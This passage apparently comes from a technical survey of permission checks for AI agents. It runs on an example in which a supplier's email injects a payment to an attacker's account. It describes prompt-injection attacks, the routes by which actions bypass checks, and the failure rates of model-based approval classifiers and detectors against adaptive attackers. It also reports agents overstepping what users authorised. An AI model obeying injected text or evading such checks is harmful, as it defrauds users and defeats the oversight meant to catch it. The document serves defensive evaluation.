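Gallo's *Beyond Proof of Possession*, a successor from September 2026, identifies two assumptions that would close this gap. Complete mediation requires every effect to pass through the check. Causal attribution requires every effect of a request to appear on that request's chain. Gallo proves that if both assumptions hold, no request can cause an operation outside its *C*₀.

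The paper also describes how to produce the evidence. An enforcement point observes each handover and signs a checkpoint that identifies the previous one and records the remaining permissions. Each checkpoint can have only one accepted successor, so presenting the same handover twice can't produce two accepted payments. If several enforcement points may receive the handover, they need a shared register of used checkpoints, and a network failure can then delay or block legitimate calls.

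This construction only attributes causes for handovers that an enforcement point observes. If a request changes a database, a queue or an agent's memory, and a timer later triggers an action based on that change, no handover connects the request to the action. Gallo admits that the same can happen with Hardy's compiler, because the user's file name reaches it as data and the compiler then writes with its own authority. The proof about confused deputies is valid under its assumptions, but the construction doesn't establish that they hold for Hardy's compiler, the case that gave the confused deputy problem its name.

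### Call 2 on a perfect chain

In the first example of this section, the check worked because Ana hadn't granted pay. Her original request, which included paying for order 118, did grant it. If the assistant reads the email and hands call 2 to the finance agent, the sets are

{read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay} = {read, pay}

The resulting permissions include pay, so the check allows €4,800 to go to account X. Ana delegated to the assistant, which delegated to the finance agent, and neither passed on more permissions than it had. The supplier isn't on the chain because he didn't delegate anything. A signed chain records who delegated to whom, but not which document prompted the delegation.

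A more precise grant would stop this payment. If *C*₀ contains "pay order 118" instead of a general permission to pay, call 2 falls outside it at every step. Progent sets the same kind of limit in advance, and the chain passes it unchanged to the payment service. The service must still check which account will receive the money, since a payment described as "order 118" could go to a different account.

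If Ana had asked the assistant to pay whatever invoices arrived today, the grant couldn't have specified the order. The finance agent's software could then reject account X only if the message included source labels showing that the account number came from an email.

A designer could also treat the email as a second origin, with its own set {read}. Gallo's model has no rule for actions with two origins, though the second paper mentions intersecting their sets as a conservative option. For Ana, intersecting the sets would wrongly refuse call 1 along with call 2, as the history rule does.

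### Recording content and delegation together

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, records tool call results and messages between agents in the same graph. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, how sensitive it is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Agents and databases have labels too. Policies forbid certain paths through the graph.

One SEAgent policy blocks calls to tools of moderate or high sensitivity if an unverified agent appears anywhere earlier on the path. In the front-door attack, the path runs from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent is trusted. Another policy blocks sensitive changes after an agent reads unfiltered external content.

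With these policies, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 39.1% against an unprotected agent. None succeeded on InjecAgent either, a second injection benchmark, which Ji and colleagues extended with attacks through poisoned reference databases. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, which contains ordinary tasks without attacks:

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, no protection | Correct calls, SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged as attacks |
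|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

These runs left out SEAgent's separate memory component. In a different version of the test, the share of correct calls on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0% with the component switched on, although the average over all tasks fell only from 73.0% to 68.3%.

The attack and usefulness figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish under the policies that stopped every attack. There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues tested the defence against the front-door attack only as a case study. They also ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, but without labels or policies, so those results don't measure wrongful refusals.

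Both wrongly flagged tasks involved Wikipedia, which had an "unfiltered" label. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted in real use. That would remove the two errors, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could use it to reach the agent.

SEAgent's policy on external content has the same flaw. If Ana's company labels the mail reader as an unfiltered external source and payments as sensitive, SEAgent blocks both payments once the assistant opens the emails.

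### Withdrawing authority during a task

Ana might cancel the payment after the assistant has passed it to the finance agent. Gallo lists three things revocation could do at that point. It could block only new handovers, which may let the finance agent finish the payment it already has. It could invalidate outstanding handovers. Or it could cancel everything that came from the request, including Ana's summary. Gallo leaves the choice to the people who build the system.

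Transaction tokens limit the problem because they should last minutes at most. The sample token in the draft lasts six minutes. But the token service may let a transaction token outlive the credential it came from, so access that Ana has lost outside the company could remain usable inside it for a few minutes, which is long enough to make a bank transfer.

Agent-ZTA leaves the credential valid and reduces what the agent can do with it. Khan and Syed distinguish the delegated authority *D* from the effective authority *E*, the part an agent may use at the moment, with *E* ⊆ *D*. Before each protected call, a component outside the model looks up reports about the agents on the path. Suppose the company's policy makes payments depend on the assistant's condition but lets lookups continue regardless:

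| Latest report | What the finance agent may do |
|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | Read and pay |
| The assistant's security has degraded | Read |
| The report on the assistant is missing or too old | Read |
| An agent on an unrelated task has degraded | Read and pay |

Reports also work in the other direction. If the finance agent reads something malicious, the software reassesses the assistant's work on the same task but not on its other tasks. In serious cases, a "jail" mode restricts the affected branch to a few harmless permissions.

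The design relies on separate monitors to detect the problem. If none detects that the supplier's email has misled the assistant, every report stays normal and call 2 passes. Refusing a call when a report is missing is safer for payments, but a monitoring failure can then stop all of them. Agent-ZTA also can't cancel a call that is already running. Khan and Syed ran no experiments, and they leave open whether their model would do better than an existing policy system configured to use the same reports.

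### Chains that cross organisations

A payment request usually leaves the company's systems, since the bank runs its own. Services must not accept a transaction token outside the trust domain it names, which is a group of systems with common security controls. The company therefore needs another credential for the bank, and any restriction it doesn't copy from the token into that credential is lost.

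The two sides may also describe permissions differently. Gallo allows for this by adding a translation *T* to the rule:

*Cᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ *T*(*Cᵢ*)

Suppose the bank recognises only a general permission to transfer money. If *T* turns "pay order 118" into that permission, every step still satisfies the formula, but the permission no longer limits the payment to that order, amount and account. Gallo treats an overly broad translation as a policy mistake and leaves checking translations to future work.

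Organisations also need a common format for the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. The June 2026 version of Prasad and colleagues' draft includes profiles that disclose the full path, part of it, or only the current actor. Ana's company may not want its bank to know which agents it uses internally. But if the bank sees only the finance agent, it can't compute the intersection itself and has to trust that the company did.

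## Approvals and other exceptions to a refusal

Any check strict enough to stop call 2 will also stop some calls that the user wants. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the order database blocks account X, but it also blocks a genuine new supplier who isn't in the database yet. If the software gives Ana's company no way to pay that supplier, someone will eventually loosen the rule for everyone, as Java developers did when they granted their programs every permission.

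The usual way to make an exception to a refusal is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. It corresponds to a privilege assertion in Java. Attackers target it because it disables part of the check. An email that can't trigger a payment by itself may still cause Ana, a validation program or a second model to approve one.

### What an endorsement covers

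The designer has to decide who may endorse, which value or call the endorsement covers, what the agent may then do with it, and how long it lasts. Suppose a new supplier, Cole, emails an invoice for €900, and Ana wants to pay it. Her approval could cover very different things:

| What Ana's approval covers | What an attacker could gain if the email is forged |
|---|---|
| One payment of €900 to the account in the email | €900 |
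| That account number, whenever the assistant uses the payment tool | Further payments of any amount to the same account |
| The whole email | Whatever the email tells the assistant to do |
| All payments until further notice | Payments to any account |

PerMIT's confirmations belong in the second row. Jiang and colleagues note that these confirmations don't even record the argument's position, so a number Ana confirmed as an invoice reference would also count as confirmed if the assistant later used it as an account number.

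The person who endorses an action needs authority over its result. Ana can approve a payment she is entitled to order, but her approval shouldn't enable one that only her finance director may order. The model that read the email shouldn't be able to endorse anything.

### Validation by a program

A program can endorse some values without human involvement. If Ana asks for a supplier's delivery date in her calendar, a quarantined model can extract the date from the email and a program can parse it. The parser accepts "9 October" but returns an error for "9 October, and pay account X". The software passes on only the parsed date, which cannot contain an instruction. A choice from a fixed list works the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original dual-model pattern already let the planner see restricted answers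 of this kind.

The value can still be false, and a long list gives the attacker many options. If the company has 300 approved suppliers and a rule accepts any of their accounts, an attacker can use an email to control which of the 300 gets the money. For order 118, the list should contain exactly one account. A program can compare the proposed account and amount with the order record, allowing call 1 and refusing call 2, and it doesn't become less accurate with repetition.

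Like any check on arguments alone, the comparison would also allow a payment for order 119, which Ana never requested. It can't help with Cole's first invoice either, because the company has no record to compare it with. Someone has to judge whether the account is Cole's, preferably after phoning him on a number that didn't come from the email.

### What the user must see

When the assistant proposes call 2, the prompt "Allow payment?" will probably fail. Ana expects that question because she has just asked for a payment, and the prompt would look the same for call 1. A more specific prompt, such as "Pay €4,800 to account X, which came from a supplier's email", gives her an amount, a payee and a source to compare with her request.

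Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing where data came from, along with its labels, which an attacker can't alter. PerMIT's prompt also repeats the user's original instruction. That would help here, because the mismatch is easier to notice when "You asked: pay order 118" appears next to €4,800 and account X.

The software should write the prompt from its own records, because a misled model might describe call 2 as "settle the balance on order 118". If the prompt must include text from the email, such as a payment reference, the software should mark it clearly as the supplier's words.

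The approval must apply to exactly what Ana saw. The software stores the proposed call with all its arguments and runs that stored call if she agrees. It then deletes the approval, so an accidental repeat needs a new one. If the software instead told the model that Ana had agreed and let it propose the payment again, the account could be different the second time.

Sometimes even the exact arguments don't show what a call will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. The command deletes only files that the build can recreate in one project, but it deletes the source code and its history in the other, because a project file defines "clean" differently.

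Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated container, records what it does, and gives a short report to a language model that acts as the approver. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In one recorded case, a script meant to check software dependencies read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers. On a benchmark called SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. On a set of tasks that Wu and colleagues built, with the harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool.

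Ana's company couldn't rehearse a bank transfer this way, since Caper can undo only changes inside its container. But the software can look up what an indirect argument refers to before requesting approval. If the payment tool accepts "order 118", the prompt should show the account that the order currently points to, and the approval should lapse if the order later points to a different one.

### How people answer permission prompts

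Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the products often make users choose between frequent prompts and review by a model that offers little transparency or control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the commands they were asked about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they do object to some kinds of request.

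A better test is to plant a bad request. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its own product.

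Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt explained the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The study compared three designs:

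| Design | Approval rate for the out-of-scope actions shown to users |
|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the user | 46% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 67% |

Some approvals were reasonable. In the design with a prompt for every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 let it read their private messages, which no task required. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs. A clear prompt may therefore give Ana a chance to catch call 2, but she may still miss it.

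*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar trend in a related task, reviewing code written by agents. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. In the same projects over the same period, the approval rate for code written by humans fell. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually fine, but this wouldn't make them better at spotting the code that wasn't.

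### Forty prompts a day

If Ana's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and she takes 20 seconds over each prompt, she spends about 13 minutes a day on approvals. Most people take less care over each prompt, since Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds when they had to decide on every action.

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, Ana sees a harmful one about every 25 days. In between, she approves 999 harmless calls. Reading them carefully takes time and never changes the result, so her attention drifts. By the time the harmful prompt arrives, she has had weeks of practice at clicking "yes". If she approves it, she may still get no feedback, because a fraudulent payment looks like any other until a supplier complains.

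If she caught 13.6% of harmful prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop one about every six months, after roughly 40 hours of reading prompts. Her actual catch rate could be lower, because the testers encountered a dangerous command in every session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the reviewer will approve a malicious action among the five hundred. These results come from modelling, not from measurements of people. For Ana, suppose validation programs handled the routine calls and left two prompts a day, including every harmful call. She would still see a harmful call every 25 days, but it would be one prompt in 50, and she could spend several minutes on each prompt without spending more time overall.

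Users also reduce permission prompts, often by approving far too much. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Most of these rules allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The last row of the table about Cole's invoice applies to these users.

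Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set in advance, so the software would still have to prompt them for those decisions. Yan suggests that after several approvals for one recipient, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Such a rule for Arden's stored account would never apply to account X. The software should let Ana decide whether to accept the rule, since Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference.

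### Planning to ask less often

An agent can also avoid some prompts by choosing its steps differently. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built FIDES, propose two measures of how much an agent depends on approvals:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of calls that need approval, counted only in tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks the agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task.

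TCR@0 covers tasks completed without any approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to strict checks. Those tests compared protected agents that could never request approval with unprotected agents that could make any call, as if someone had approved every one.

The planner Prudentia uses the same labels and checks as FIDES, but it also shows the model the policies, including which tools require a trusted context, and whether its context is still trusted. Before the model opens a variable containing untrusted text, it has to give a reason for reading the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can often avoid opening the variable.

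If the model needs to read untrusted text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse it first. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a list of ten things to do. Reading the email without endorsement makes the context untrusted, so each of the ten actions needs approval. Endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one. If no consequential calls will follow, the agent can read the text without asking.

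They tested the agents on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed across the benchmark | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, asks about every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's gain over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. With no limit on approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8. Prudentia therefore needed roughly one approval for every four completed tasks, compared with one for every two with FIDES.

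On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would allow the right ones and stop the attacks. That assumption matters most for endorsement. If one of the ten items in the email is "pay €4,800 to account X", Ana's single click endorses the payment too, unless she spots it in a page of text. Ten separate prompts would at least have shown her the payment by itself. For the release of private data, Kolluri and colleagues chose to have the user approve each call rather than give blanket permission, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation, and the same argument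 applies to payments.

### A model in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a language-model classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

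Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without the classifier. The classifier checks other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow its actions. It also removes the tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

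Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, among 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft allowed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

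At these rates, Ana's 40 calls a day would lead to one wrongful refusal about every six days and one missed harmful call about every five months. If Anthropic's testers took her place, a harmful call would get through about once a month. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different kinds of action. But in the planted-command test, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands that testers had mostly approved.

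Other results from August 2026 are harder to interpret. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks against it, and the classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another outside company found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so that test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

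When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is designed never to grant an exception for some actions, such as sending secrets outside. To allow one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends isolated environments, and warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little context about the environment.

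For Ana's request, such a classifier would receive "Pay order 118", a database lookup and two proposed payments, but not the lookup's result or the email. Since Ana named no account or amount, it couldn't determine which payment belongs to order 118. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance to keep injected text away from the classifier. In one of its examples, an agent guesses which job the user meant and tries to cancel it, and the classifier should block the cancellation. By the same reasoning, the classifier might block both of Ana's payments, and she would have to approve call 1 herself unless a program had already compared it with the order record.

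## Testing whether a permission check works

Someone at Ana's company may have to judge a permission check they didn't build, because the company bought it from a supplier or got it with an agent framework (a library of ready-made code for building agents). The check can fail because some calls never reach it, or because it makes the wrong decision about calls that do. The reviewer should look first for calls that bypass the check, since perfect decisions about the payment tool won't help if the assistant can pay in some other way that isn't checked.

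### Every route to a payment

A good way to test a permission check is to start from the effect, here money leaving the company's account, and list every way the assistant could cause it. Confirming that each tool asks for permission isn't enough, because one effect can have several routes. Testers can try these routes safely with a dummy bank account.

| Route | How it can avoid a check on tool calls | Test |
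|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The check sees "run this script", and the script contacts the bank | Put a €1 transfer in a script and have the assistant run it |
| Browser request | The check sees a click, and the web page turns it into a payment | Submit the bank's own web form |
| Sub-agent | The finance agent has its own tools and credential | Ask it for a payment that Ana didn't request |
| Tool that calls other tools | The check sees "process invoice", and that tool contacts the payment service itself | Process an invoice that names account X |
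| Parallel call | Holding one call may not hold the others proposed with it | Propose two payments together and leave one waiting for approval |

After each test, the reviewer compares the bank's records with the check's log. A payment with no matching approval in the log bypassed the check. The reviewer should also search the files and settings the assistant can read for the payment credential, because the assistant could use a stray credential later even if it never did during the test. Zhou and Zhang recommend examining the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did.

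Some systems enforce limits closer to where an action takes effect. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that supply tools through MCP. These systems can cover routes that a check inside the framework doesn't observe, provided someone can translate "pay order 118" into a rule about web requests.

Shell commands are hard to cover because one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, adapted both Progent's rules and a CaMeL-style policy, which the software fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted, to shell commands. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks across five models. The CaMeL-style version left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the result applies only to these adaptations. It still suggests that a policy written for payment and email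 tools may not work when moved to a command line.

Pause and stop controls need testing too. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested them in six agent frameworks. In one experiment, 215 of 1,200 runs got past the control, but none of 1,200 did when an extra layer enforced it. The frameworks also differed in how they handled repeated calls and timeouts. To test Ana's assistant, the reviewer could cut the connection just after call 1 and check whether the bank receives a second payment.

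### What three frameworks check by default

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Shah and Kathrotia write that framework defaults lag behind research on access control. As evidence, they cite *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit by the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic. Mellafe Zuvic checked whether, after a model proposes a call, the framework applies a fixed rule to the actual argument values before running it, and refuses the call unless the rule clearly allows it.

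- **LangChain and LangGraph** find the proposed tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but its return value doesn't stop the call.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments.
- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, limits the available actions through a fixed list and the permissions of the key. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and other values that the model supplied.

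All three therefore limit which tools the agent has, and none checks argument values by default. Call 2 would run, because €4,800 is a valid amount and account X is a valid account number. Developers can add their own check or an approval step, so the audit doesn't prove that finished products are vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic read only public code and couldn't see what Stripe's remote server might check. The audit also promotes its author's own check, ScopeGate, but it names the exact code versions, so anyone can verify the findings.

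*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a scan of public agent code. Of 617 security findings, 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without validating it. The 64% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show how many agents have the problem.

Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration uses a method worth copying. It gives the framework a fixed proposal to change a merchant's payout account, so the test doesn't depend on an attack fooling a model. LangChain made the change in a simulated shop, but ScopeGate blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on a list written by the operator.

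A set of 48 deliberately odd calls also exposed a bug in an early version of ScopeGate. The check accepted the special value "not a number" (NaN) as an amount, because testing whether NaN is over the limit returns false. A reviewer should try such values, along with negative amounts, extra spaces and look-alike letters in account names.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

After confirming that calls reach the check, the reviewer tests its decisions. Most of the attack results for the systems described so far come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its four simulated environments has tools, invented data, user tasks and injected goals, such as sending money to an attacker. The benchmark places text promoting one of these goals in data the agent will read during its task.

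AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected goal from the same environment. Banking, for example, has 16 user tasks and nine injected goals, which makes 144 cases. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in total, and a later one has 949 because it adds goals to the office environment. Program code inspects the agent's answer and the final state of the environment to produce three scores:

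- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when the data contains an injection.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the injected goal.

None of these scores isolates the effect of the permission check. When an attack fails, the check may have refused the call, or the model may never have proposed it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks on office tasks with Progent on or off. The small model they used read the injected text but only answered the user's question.

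Testing the permission check matters when a company switches to a cheaper model. In Mellafe Zuvic's own attack tests, 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden call in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

Benign utility has a similar problem, since a harmless task can fail because the check wrongly refused a call or because the model made a mistake. To separate the two, the reviewer can run the same tasks with the check recording its decisions but not enforcing them.

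### Newer benchmarks

Most of AgentDojo's injections try to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the task already under way. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. In Ana's case, an email might state that order 118 now costs €1,900, which would change the amount of the existing payment without adding a second one.

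The table shows averages over five models, in percent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 95.3 |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT, only removing suspicious text | 6.6 | 98.0 |
| DRIFT, also checking calls against a plan | 7.0 | 88.9 |
| ARGUS, which looks for evidence that supports each call | 9.8 | 78.9 |
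| Progent | 15.4 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Progent hardly helped because the harmful call used a tool the task needed, and the correct value became known only during the task. In a closer look at two of the models, Progent blocked eight of the 116 harmful calls they proposed. All eight blocks came from rules on arguments rather than rules on which tools the agent may use.

With DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text, explicit demands succeeded only 2.4% of the time. False statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, probably because "the authorised total is $1,074.99" reads like ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source entitled to set it, the same rule that distinguished Ana's two payments.

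CaMeL comes closest to that rule and let through the fewest attacks, but its agent completed only 13.3% of the harmless tasks, far below what its developers reported on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies and labels for this test themselves, and other policies might do better. The low attack rate is hard to interpret because an agent that rarely finishes a task has fewer chances to do damage.

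Two other 2026 benchmarks address gaps in AgentDojo. AgentDyn uses open-ended tasks in which the agent must follow some third-party instructions. Narisetty and colleagues write that it revealed problems with policies and excessive refusals in Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT. Shah and Kathrotia write that agents tested on APEX-Harm often delivered correct work but also did something unauthorised. Completing a task therefore doesn't show that the agent stayed within its permissions.

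### Attackers who know the defence

All these benchmarks use attacks that someone wrote in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave attackers that opportunity against 12 published defences. They used four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient method, which uses a model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text
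- reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks by rewarding successful ones
- a search program, which generates variants and keeps the most promising
- people competing to break the defences

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Robust Prompt Optimization | Above 95% for the first two |
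| Extra training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The clearest comparison is for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, because both of its results come from AgentDojo's agent tasks. The fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the search program succeeded 96% of the time.

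MELON, which runs the model a second time with the user's request masked and compares the two runs, had done well against fixed attacks. The search program got past it 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with that information. The more successful attacks made the model behave differently in the second run, so the comparison no longer detected them.

The human attackers together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them. These attackers had large budgets and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing Ana wouldn't see. But a determined stranger could buy the same product and practise on it.

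In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences, with attack success rates above 50% against each.

### Adaptive tests of labels, plans and limits

None of the 12 defences tracks labels, fixes a plan in advance, or applies a separate policy to each tool call, so the results don't show whether systems that do, such as FIDES, CaMeL and Progent, would withstand the same attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote that no one had yet systematically and independently tested such designs in this way.

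Their own adaptive test covers Progent. They targeted the part that depends on a language model, the policy writer, with injections that presented a harmful call as a routine and already authorised step. The percentages are averages over three environments and three runs:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No Progent, standard attack | 25.8 | 45.2 |
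| Progent, standard attack | 4.2 | 27.1 |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6 | 25.8 |

The attack failed against Progent, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording aimed at the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one small open model and one attack template, and they work for a company that builds agent security tools. Their paper isn't peer-reviewed, unlike the one Nasr and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference.

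Fixed rules may well do better than detectors, because rewording an email can't change which account is stored for order 118. The attacker would have to find a weaker point, such as a field with the wrong label, a policy that a model may widen, or Ana's approval. A useful adaptive test therefore has to attack those points, which rewriting the injected text alone would probably miss. Zhang and colleagues don't provide such a test for CaMeL, because they optimised some of their attacks to escape a detector, not to defeat CaMeL.

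### What zero successful attacks can show

Suppose a supplier reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded. If each attack were an independent trial with the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.48%

So the true rate could be almost one in 200. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

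The trials aren't independent, though, because the 629 cases reuse 27 injected goals, often with the same wording around each. In the extreme case where only the goal mattered, the test would amount to 27 trials and the upper bound would be about 10.5%.

Attackers also get more than one attempt. At a true success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, against an adaptive attacker in coding environments. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a model attack over several rounds and found that counting only its first turn gives success rates of 0% to 1%.

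Even the calculation for 200 attacks assumes that they are drawn at random. An attacker who can practise will discard the failures and send the one email that worked, so random trials can't put a bound on that attacker's success rate, however many are run.

A fixed rule always gives the same decision for the same call and records, so a reviewer learns more from checking which calls it allows than from counting failed attacks. Those counts are more useful for the parts that depend on a model, such as a policy writer or a classifier.

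### How wrongful refusals add up

A low refusal rate per call can still disrupt many tasks. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of calls, independently of one another, the share of 20-call tasks that finish without a wrongful refusal is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

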